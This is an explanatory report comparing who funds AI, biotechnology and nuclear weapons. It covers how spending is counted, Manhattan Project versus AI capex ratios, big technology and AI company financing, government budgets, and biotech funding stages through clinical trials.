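# Investment in AI compared with biotechnology and nuclear weapons: who pays, why, and what it means for risk

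## What is being compared and how the money is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear technology can each be used for peaceful or destructive ends, but they are funded differently. Companies and their investors pay for most AI. Governments fund the research that biotechnology starts from, and private investors then finance promising products in stages. Only states buy nuclear weapons. These differences affect risk because whoever pays for a technology has a large say in how fast it advances and how much effort goes into making it safe.

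In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for data centres, chips and other long-lived assets at $720 billion to $740 billion. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion at the time, or some $36 billion in today's money. Writers often compare these figures, although the first covers one year of planned investment by four companies and the second covers the entire cost of a weapons programme.

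*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually note that both technologies arose from scientific breakthroughs, have civil and military uses, matter strategically to rival states and could cause harm on a global scale. They also acknowledge large differences, including that private industry dominates AI while the state took control of nuclear technology early. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Comparing spending can be useful in the same way, provided that the figures measure comparable things.

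### What dual use means

EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's export rules, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The legal text, quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, also includes anything that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. One control list therefore covers all three fields. According to the European Parliament, the list includes nuclear materials, electronics and computers, and it implements the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, through which states coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials.

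The distinction between civil and military use works less well for biology, where the feared user may be a terrorist group or a careless laboratory. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) classes nuclear technology and AI as dual-use, but not genetic engineering. He notes that the genetic engineering classification describes biotechnology policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for experiments with recombined DNA, and that both the technology and the perceived threat have changed since. All three fields are dual-use under a wider definition, which covers any technology that can serve beneficial or civil purposes and also military or harmful ones.

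The three technologies are very different to govern. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, examines nuclear, biological and information technology together. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which published the volume, observed that governments broadly agree on restricting access to the technology behind nuclear weapons but have no such agreement for the other two fields. It also observed that many biologists oppose limits on research.

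### Three fields and three purposes

In each field, some spending builds a civil industry and some buys weapons or other military tools. Both are capability spending, which makes a technology more powerful or more widely used. Each field also has protective spending, which goes towards preventing or limiting the harm the technology can do.

| Field | Civil industry | Weapons or military use | Protection |
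|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Models, chips and data centres for businesses and consumers | Intelligence analysis, targeting, autonomous weapons | AI safety research, testing of models for dangerous abilities |
| Biotechnology | Drugs, vaccines, crops, industrial enzymes | Biological weapons, which an international treaty bans | Disease surveillance, laboratory security, stockpiles of vaccines and drugs |
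| Nuclear technology | Power stations, reactor fuel, medical isotopes | Warheads, missiles, bombers and submarines | Inspections, security of nuclear materials, nonproliferation programmes |

The usual comparison sets the whole civil AI industry against one nuclear weapons programme. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026), for example, compares nearly $1.6 trillion of investment in AI since 2013 with the Manhattan Project's $36 billion. The AI money went into products meant for sale, which the Manhattan Project did not make. Stine (2009) raised the same difficulty in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the US Congress that compared the bomb programme with energy research. She wrote that the bomb had a single goal and the government was its only customer, whereas new energy technology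 has to find buyers in a market. An AI data centre is more like new energy technology in this respect than like the bomb.

A fairer comparison stays within one column of the grid. It compares data centres with nuclear power stations and drug factories, the Manhattan Project with military AI, and AI safety research with biosecurity and nuclear inspections. The columns can overlap, however. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project, ran civilian and military work together, and a chip that a company buys to answer customers' questions could later run software for an army. A workable rule is to classify spending by the payer's purpose at the time, though the capability may later move to another column.

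### Kinds of money

Commonly cited figures for AI investment measure different things. Stanford University's yearly AI Index defines private investment as venture capital and private equity that goes into AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Corporate investment is a wider category that also includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings of shares. A merger can add a very large sum to this total without paying for any new research, because the buyer's money goes to the previous owners.

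Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. It leaves out salaries and electricity, and at a company like Amazon it includes warehouses that have little to do with AI. Figures for the current year are partly forecasts. Fitzgerald's totals for the four companies' 2026 plans rose from more than $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. The top of the range fell by $5 billion in October, after Microsoft lowered its plan because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. By the end of September the four had spent just over $515 billion.

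Research and development budgets measure the cost of finding things out, and they can overlap with capex when a company builds a laboratory. It also matters whether a statistic counts research by who pays for it or by who carries it out, since governments pay universities and companies to do much of theirs. Public money can be counted at three stages. A legislature makes an appropriation, which authorises an agency to spend. The agency then signs contracts and awards grants, which create obligations, and the treasury later pays the bills as outlays. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and development*, the official American series, records obligations, while Stine compared the Manhattan Project with federal outlays. The same grant can therefore appear under three different years, depending on which stage a statistician counts.

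Yearly spending and cumulative totals are easy to confuse. Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* reports a projection by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI data centres and related infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet* gives the same economist's estimate as about $9 trillion and 3.2 percent of GDP, so the projection is not settled. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, plans to spend $518 billion "in coming years". Without the number of years, that total cannot be converted to a yearly figure and compared with a government's annual budget.

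### Double counting

Suppose an investor buys $1 of new shares in an AI company, which counts as $1 of private investment. The company spends the dollar on computing time, and its cloud supplier, a firm that rents out the computers in its data centres, records $1 of revenue. The supplier spends the money on chips, which adds $1 to its capex, and the chip maker records $1 of sales. An analyst who adds up investment, cloud revenue, capex and chip sales will report $4 of AI spending, although the investor put in only $1 and the only new equipment is $1 worth of chips. In practice each firm keeps some of the money for wages, power and profit, so the exaggeration is less than fourfold, but it grows with each transaction the analyst includes.

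Sometimes the money returns to the company it came from. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities backed by the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Where this backing is cash that Meta spends on their chips, the suppliers are financing their own sales. Adding the chip makers' funding of Meta to Meta's capex would count that money twice.

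A total can also leave out spending. Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), observes that specialised developers, property trusts and private equity funds increasingly build data centres and lease the capacity to the large technology companies. When the tenant treats the lease as rent, the building appears in the developer's capex, not the tenant's, so a total for the four big companies misses it.

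Counting at only one point in the chain avoids double counting. Epoch AI, a research institute, counts the physical assets that end up in the United States. Its total is data-centre construction, from the Census Bureau's survey, plus spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend, plus its own estimate for networking equipment. It excludes share sales and cloud contracts. The weak point is the assumption that computer spending above the trend measures spending on AI, because some of the extra computers may serve ordinary business and companies may also be cutting other computer purchases to pay for AI.

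### Inflation and the size of the economy

Old sums must be converted before they can be compared with new ones. Adjusting for inflation gives an estimate of what the money would buy today, which depends on the price index used. Stine used the GDP price index to convert the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion into $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The venture investor Tunguz (2025), in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, used consumer prices and gave $36 billion in 2025 dollars. The two figures differ partly because of inflation since 2008 and partly because of the choice of index.

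Spending as a share of GDP measures how much of its resources a country committed. It can show a very different trend from spending adjusted only for inflation. ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy, calculates that research and development spending in the United States has risen by about 1,670 percent since 1955 after inflation. As a share of GDP, it rose by only 22 percent between 1964 and 2024, because the economy grew as well.

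Shares of GDP can also mislead, because a peak year gives a higher figure than an average. Tunguz puts American railway building at 6.0 percent of GDP, taking 1870 as its peak. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, an average over 1870 to 1890, is 2.2 percent. For the interstate highways, Tunguz gives 2.0 percent and Van Nieuwerburgh 1.1 percent. A writer can make the AI build-out look smaller than the railways by using the peak figure, or larger by using the average.

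### The Manhattan Project against AI capex

The most popular comparison, between the cost of the Manhattan Project and the four companies' planned capex for 2026, shows how much these choices matter. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a cost of $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945, and Stine gives $2.2 billion up to 1946. Both are close to the round figure of $2 billion, and $36 billion is a fair conversion of that into current prices. The planned capex is about $730 billion at the middle of Fitzgerald's range.

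One year of AI investment is 20 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project. Spread over four years, the project cost about $9 billion a year in current prices, so the ratio of annual spending is 80 to 1. With Stine's five fiscal years, it would be nearer 100 to 1.

The gap is much smaller as a share of the economy. Stine puts the project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 percent of American GDP. For AI, Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that American investment in AI and data centres will reach about 2 percent of GDP in 2026, and other forecasts of up to 2.5 percent. On these forecasts, AI's share would be five or six times the project's.

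| Comparison | Manhattan Project | AI in 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project against one year | $36 billion | $730 billion | 20 to 1 |
| Average year against one year | $9 billion | $730 billion | 80 to 1 |
| Peak year against one year, as shares of US GDP | 0.4% | 2% to 2.5% | 5 or 6 to 1 |

Most of the fall from 80 to 6 comes from economic growth. After inflation, the American economy is roughly eight times as large as in 1945, which alone brings 80 down to about 10. The rest comes from using the project's peak year instead of its average. The comparison is still inexact because the companies build some data centres abroad, and because the Manhattan Project's total includes the cost of running its plants, which capex leaves out.

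In his widely read table, Tunguz puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent of GDP, more than twice Stine's figure. He describes every entry as spending in a single peak year, but the $36 billion he lists is the cost of the whole project. That cost was $2 billion at the time, or 0.9 percent of 1945 American GDP of roughly $220 billion, so his percentage would be right only if the government had spent it all in one year. The error makes the AI build-out look only two or three times as large as the bomb programme. Stine's figure is less uncertain, but she names 1946 as the peak year and Brookings names 1944. The Brookings date seems likelier, because her total through 1946 is only about $0.3 billion more than the Brookings total through 1945.

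Spending can also be compared with the payer's means. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal outlays, while the government was also paying for a world war. The Irish Times reports that the 2026 capital expenditure of the four companies and the software firm Oracle, forecast at $801 billion, will equal 113 percent of the cash their operations bring in. They will have to find the remaining $93 billion from reserves, lenders or new shareholders. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of spending and the other a share of income, and a government can tax. Still, the AI build-out is a much larger burden on these five companies than the bomb was on the federal budget.

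## Who pays for AI and how much

Companies and investors supply most of the money for AI, and they supplied far more in 2025 and 2026 than in any earlier year. Investors fund AI companies, while large technology companies pay to build the data centres that run the models. These two kinds of spending overlap, because AI companies spend much of their investors' money renting those data centres.

### Investment in AI companies

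Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130 percent from 2024. Private investment made up $344.7 billion of this and grew at nearly the same rate. Mergers and acquisitions made up most of the rest, at about $214 billion. Corporate investment had earlier fallen from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023.

Most of the private money went to a few very large deals. Investors made 28 deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. Of the 5,505 deals in 2025, 4,464 were for less than $50 million. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a single funding round of $40 billion, equal to 12 percent of private AI investment worldwide.

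American companies received $285.9 billion of the private investment, 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies received. Stanford HAI warns that this understates Chinese spending because it leaves out government guidance funds, state investment funds that seek both a profit and progress towards official goals. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025, although the periods differ. The guidance funds' investment averages less than $8 billion a year, so even if they invested much more than that in recent years, China's total would still be far below the American total for 2025. In March 2025, China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

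### Capital expenditure

The largest technology companies now spend more on data centres and chips than investors put into all AI companies together. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the capital spending of the five biggest American builders, taken from their filings. The five spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, before the surge. The table shows their later spending in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance as listed by Fitzgerald, except for Oracle's, which is the NBER paper's forecast.

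| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

Other counts put the 2025 total above $400 billion. Much of the difference comes from Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figure leaves out the second half of the calendar year. The AI Index puts Google's 2025 figure at more than $150 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the $91 billion in Alphabet's own accounts, the better source.

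In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with results, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion, according to Fitzgerald, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion of that. 罗 (2026) reported in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*, an article for a Chinese business newspaper, that Alphabet and Microsoft spent less than analysts had forecast. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, about $4 billion less than forecast.

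For 2027, Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", but neither gave a figure. Outside estimates are all near $1 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend that much, Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for five, and Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

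### How the companies finance it

The big technology companies first paid for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services, but those profits no longer cover the cost. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft, which had $18.6 billion left.

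Companies borrow to fill the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and LaC News24 cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of another $400 billion of debt in 2027. The companies are also raising money from shareholders. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta plans to issue up to $95 billion of shares, its largest equity fundraising. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

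Leasing moves part of the cost of AI infrastructure to other companies' accounts. Meta has agreed to provide 20 percent of the $41 billion needed to build data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Its partners will provide the remaining amount, about $33 billion, and Meta will rent the data centres for years after they open in 2028 and 2029. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, made a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

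OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they depend on investors. They rent most of their computing power, and the AI Index puts their computing costs for 2025 at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元* (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). It sold shares to the public in November.

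That initial public offering (IPO) was the largest ever, not counting the extra shares that the banks running an IPO may buy. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The sale raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion that went to the company's founders for shares they sold. Anthropic therefore received about $144 billion from the two fundraisings, more than four times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

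Some of the investors are also suppliers. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and Alphabet and Amazon already held large stakes. Anthropic has computing contracts worth roughly $637 billion with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and four other suppliers, according to a tally from the company's prospectus in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

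The deals with Google show how the money circles back:

1. Google buys shares in Anthropic.
2. Anthropic uses cash from Google and other investors to rent Google's computers, and expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033.
3. Google adds the contract to its backlog, the work that customers have ordered but that it has not yet booked as revenue. The backlog passed $460 billion in April, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).
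4. Google can point to the backlog when it asks its own shareholders and lenders to pay for more data centres.

The computing is real, and Anthropic sells much of it on to customers. But if Anthropic's sales collapsed, Google would lose a large customer, its shares in Anthropic would lose value at the same time, and it would still own the data centres. Google's parent, Alphabet, also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

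### What AI companies earn

Revenue pays some of AI companies' computing bills, and its growth persuades investors to provide the rest. The companies usually advertise a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is much higher than the revenue it books that year. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its booked revenue for the year was $4.59 billion.

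Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than its earlier announcements because American securities rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in it, though not the part-year figures. *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic said in May that its run rate was above $47 billion, but it left the run-rate figure blank when it first filed the prospectus in October.

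The revenue looks less secure because five customers provided about a quarter of it in those nine months. Futurum Group also notes that Anthropic books revenue gross, including its partners' share, which makes its sales look larger than those of a company that books only its own share.

OpenAI has filed confidentially to list its shares, so it has not published accounts of this kind. Its figures come from executives, investor presentations and leaks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, cites unnamed people who put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast. Press reports in September had put the figure at almost $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears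 $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the reduction partly to a different accounting treatment, though the article appeared on a minor news site.

The next table compares OpenAI and Anthropic. The quarterly revenue and losses come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which took OpenAI's figures from reports of an investor presentation. The commitments come from the reports already cited on Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's finances, and they cover different periods.

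| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Computing commitments | about $750 billion | about $637 billion |

OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's most quoted loss for that period, $80.7 billion, is much larger mostly because it includes a $72.4 billion accounting effect that involved no cash payment. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed the holders rose with its valuation.

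Together the two companies have committed to spend almost $1.4 trillion on computing. At their third-quarter rate, their combined revenue would be $108 billion a year. They can meet these commitments only if their sales grow several times over or investors keep funding them.

### What governments pay

The United States government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Stanford HAI's figures show that private investors put about $471 billion into American AI companies over the same period, 23 times as much. The government total probably misses classified work and AI inside larger weapons programmes, but these would have to be enormous for government spending to come close to private investment.

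In Europe, the state has promised more relative to private investment. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the plan included a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. The fund is about as large as all private investment in European AI companies in 2025 ($20.9 billion). But it is a multi-year commitment that depends partly on private partners, so the yearly public contribution is much smaller.

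Military budgets for AI are rising from a low base. For the 2026 financial year, the US Department of Defense asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them a separate budget line. Most of this was for uncrewed aircraft, so only a small part was for software. The four largest technology companies spent more than the whole request, about $16 billion, on capex in an average week of the third quarter of 2026. Private investors also put $5.3 billion into AI companies in the defence sector in 2025.

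Governments also help in ways that spending totals don't include. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres and to make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for them, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. It later asked the federal energy regulator to speed up grid connections for large users. Congress also restored a tax rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. The rule mostly delays taxes, but the delay helps companies that are short of cash.

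Some states invest directly. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that plans to spend $100 billion to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. The partners announced it at the White House, but the American government did not invest.

### Can the spending pay for itself?

The assets bought with the four companies' planned capex for 2026 alone, $730 billion, would have to earn roughly $200 billion in their first year, after paying for wages and electricity. About $90 billion of that would cover the assets' loss of value, and $110 billion would give investors a return of 15 percent, the rate that Wachter and Wachter use. This estimate assumes that the capex divides in the same way as Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure. Alphabet reports that about 65 percent of that spending goes on servers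 and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres with lives of 7 to 40 years. The estimate also assumes that the buildings last 20 years.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If AI assets lose a quarter of their value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the required earnings rise to about $290 billion. Either sum is well above OpenAI and Anthropic's $108 billion of annualised revenue, which is before costs. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the same capital spending also serves ordinary cloud customers, advertising and Amazon's warehouses.

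Optimists can point to the fast growth of the cloud businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, and revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud rose 48 percent. Amazon's management believes its cloud division can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's AI products had reached a run rate of $37 billion in April, more than double that of a year earlier, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters covered by its prospectus, but returned to a loss in the third.

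Sceptics have evidence from the same companies. Part of the cloud growth comes from AI developers spending investors' money, which is weaker evidence of demand than sales to ordinary businesses. Microsoft's order backlog stopped growing in the third quarter, at $677 billion. OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November after customers gave its newest model a lukewarm reception. Meta has no cloud business, so it must recover its spending through advertising and its own AI products. Its management says its Muse model is very expensive to run and will become profitable only as costs fall and sales grow.

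Users may gain a great deal from AI without paying enough to cover its cost. Stanford HAI cites a survey-based estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it. The companies that own the data centres receive none of that value. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, roughly 8.5 percent of those who use it each week.

Investors have become harder to please. Alphabet's shares fell more than 9 percent after it reported its third-quarter results, despite growth in its cloud business. On the same day, Oracle's shares rose by as much as 13 percent when it predicted lower capital spending and more than $30 billion of free cash flow in its 2029 financial year. Yet investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale. The price later fell below the $83 offer price, then recovered to 45 percent above it by early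 December. These swings suggest that investors disagree about which companies will profit, but they do not show whether the industry as a whole will.

### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become for the companies' investment to make sense. They use revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe from what they do. If managers are trying to make money, they will not spend $2 trillion unless they expect it to earn at least its cost.

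Wachter and Wachter first estimate how much AI capital existed before the surge. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 by the five companies in the capex table was just enough to replace equipment that was wearing out. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the total stock was $155 billion divided by 0.25, or $620 billion.

In their model, the amount of capital that a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If AI becomes *m* times as productive, the companies will want *m* times as much capital. They invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, counting the estimate for 2027, and that money has to cover three things:

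- replacing a quarter of the old stock in the first year, which costs $155 billion
- expanding the stock from $620 billion to *m* times $620 billion
- replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years

Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The companies are therefore behaving as if AI had made their capital and workers about 2.7 times as productive. The paper calls a jump of this size a boom. Because the AI sector was only about 3 percent of the economy, one boom adds 5 percent to GDP by 2030. That is still much more than the economist Daron Acemoglu expected. He estimated AI's effect task by task and found that it would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

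Wachter and Wachter then allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50 percent probability. This produces three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Gain in GDP by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

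The probabilities deserve much less confidence than the figure of 2.7, because Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent to represent the greatest uncertainty and did not derive it from investment data. In the moderate scenario, AI fully justifies the spending up to 2027, but yearly investment then falls to $441 billion, about 60 percent below the 2027 estimate. Chip makers and builders that had expanded to serve a trillion-dollar market would lose most of their orders.

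The inference fails if managers are wrong to expect a boom, which Wachter and Wachter acknowledge is possible. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than their customers turned out to need. If customers prove similarly unwilling to pay for AI, the investments will lose money, some borrowers may default and the predicted growth will not arrive.

Competition could also push spending too high. If each company expects to win most of the market, their combined investment will exceed what the market can support, even if they all judge the technology correctly. Wachter and Wachter test this by repeating the calculation for each company as though it would be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so every company still appears to expect a large gain. But they cannot all be the only survivor, so their combined spending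 could still be too high.

The 2027 estimate provides 44 percent of the total investment, but if the five companies spent only as much in 2027 as the paper forecasts for 2026, *m* would fall only from 2.7 to about 2.4. Other errors could make the estimate too low. Part of the spending in 2022 went on warehouses and offices, so the original stock of AI capital was smaller than $620 billion and the implied jump is larger. Cautious managers may also be investing less than their beliefs would justify.

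Another weakness is that Wachter and Wachter assume that financing adjusts without friction and that each company weighs the full cost of what it builds. A company that leases its data centres, or sells shares to its own chip suppliers, passes some of the risk of failure to others. It may then go ahead with a project it would have rejected if it had to bear the whole loss, and its spending would overstate how productive it expects AI to be. The paper has not gone through peer review, and one of its two authors works at the investment firm Point72.

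## Who pays for biotechnology and how much

Different payers fund a new drug at different stages of its development. Governments fund much of the basic research. Venture investors pay to turn a discovery into a drug candidate and begin testing it, and large drug companies or stock-market investors usually pay for the biggest trials. Each payer waits for a result before committing more money. Biotechnology also includes crops and industrial enzymes, but medicines attract most of the private money.

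### Public research and the first investors

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, gives most of its budget to scientists at universities and hospitals. *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016* (Cleary and colleagues, 2018) traced the published research behind 210 new drugs. NIH grants totalling more than $100 billion had supported research related to all of them. Over 90 percent of that money funded research on the biological targets that drugs act on, such as a protein that makes a tumour grow, rather than on the drugs themselves. The method counts any NIH-funded paper about a target, so it shows that public research came before the drugs but not that each drug depended on it.

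American universities can patent discoveries made with federal money and license them to companies. A new company's founders then raise a small seed round, followed by a series A, usually the first large investment from venture firms. The money pays for finding a suitable molecule and testing it in cells and animals. If the results are good, the company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, for permission to test it in people. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) gives success rates for large companies which imply that about 35 percent of discovery projects get this far.

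Venture investors have been putting less money into early-stage biotech companies. BioSpace's *AI-Focused Fund Breakout Raises $114M To Support Early-Stage Biotechs* (2026) cites J.P. Morgan's count of 228 seed and series A rounds worth $10.6 billion in 2024 and 191 worth $8.7 billion in 2025. BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) reports that these rounds raised $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 15 percent less than a year earlier, while total venture funding rose 22 percent.

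Even these figures probably overstate the money going to new science, because a series A company can be fairly mature. Beeline Medicines raised $426 million in its series A in 2026, but it had acquired five drug candidates from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and the most advanced was already in mid-stage trials. BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026) quotes an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, who says that companies at least five years old raise many of the largest early rounds.

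### Clinical trials

Trials in people normally have three phases, each larger and more expensive than the last. The table's success rates for trials and review come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), an analysis by the American trade group BIO and its partners. The first row uses the estimate from Paul and colleagues.

| Stage | Usual payer | Result that releases the next money | Share that succeed |
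|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Public grants, seed and series A investors | The drug works in animals and the regulator allows human trials | 35% |
| Phase 1, usually a few dozen people | Venture investors | People tolerate a useful dose | 52% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Later venture rounds, stock market | Patients appear to benefit | 29% |
| Phase 3, often thousands of patients | Large drug companies, stock market | A larger trial confirms the benefit | 58% |
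| Regulator's review | Whoever owns the drug | Approval for sale | 91% |

Of 100 candidates that enter Phase 1, 52 reach Phase 2, 15 reach Phase 3 and about 8 win approval. Other counts differ a little. A consultant quoted by the financial data company S&P Global (2026) says about 60 percent pass Phase 1.

Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug works. Investors therefore pay much more for a company that has passed it or seems likely to. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of the venture rounds counted by the trade publication BioPharma Dive (2026) went to companies that already had a drug in human trials. Some of these rounds fund work in more than one phase. Corxel Pharmaceuticals, for example, raised $287 million in January to finish a Phase 2 trial of a weight-loss pill, start another in diabetes and prepare for Phase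 3.

Few start-ups can pay for Phase 3 from venture money alone, so many sell shares to the public. Kailera Therapeutics raised $600 million privately in 2025, the largest round for an American biotechnology company that year. It finished Phase 2 trials of an obesity pill in China in February 2026 and raised $625 million in a record IPO a few months later. Parabilis Medicines, which is developing a cancer drug, beat that record in June with $670 million. Twenty-two biopharma companies raised $7.5 billion through IPOs in the first nine months of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan figures in *Biotech IPOs raise $7.5B as sector’s performance rally flattens* (Masson, 2026). BioSpace counted only eight such IPOs in all of 2025.

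The other route is a deal with a large drug company, which has the staff to run big trials and sell the drug around the world. Large companies need these deals because their patents expire and cheaper copies then take much of their sales. BioPharma Dive counted 38 acquisitions in roughly the first half of 2026, almost two-thirds of them worth $1 billion or more.

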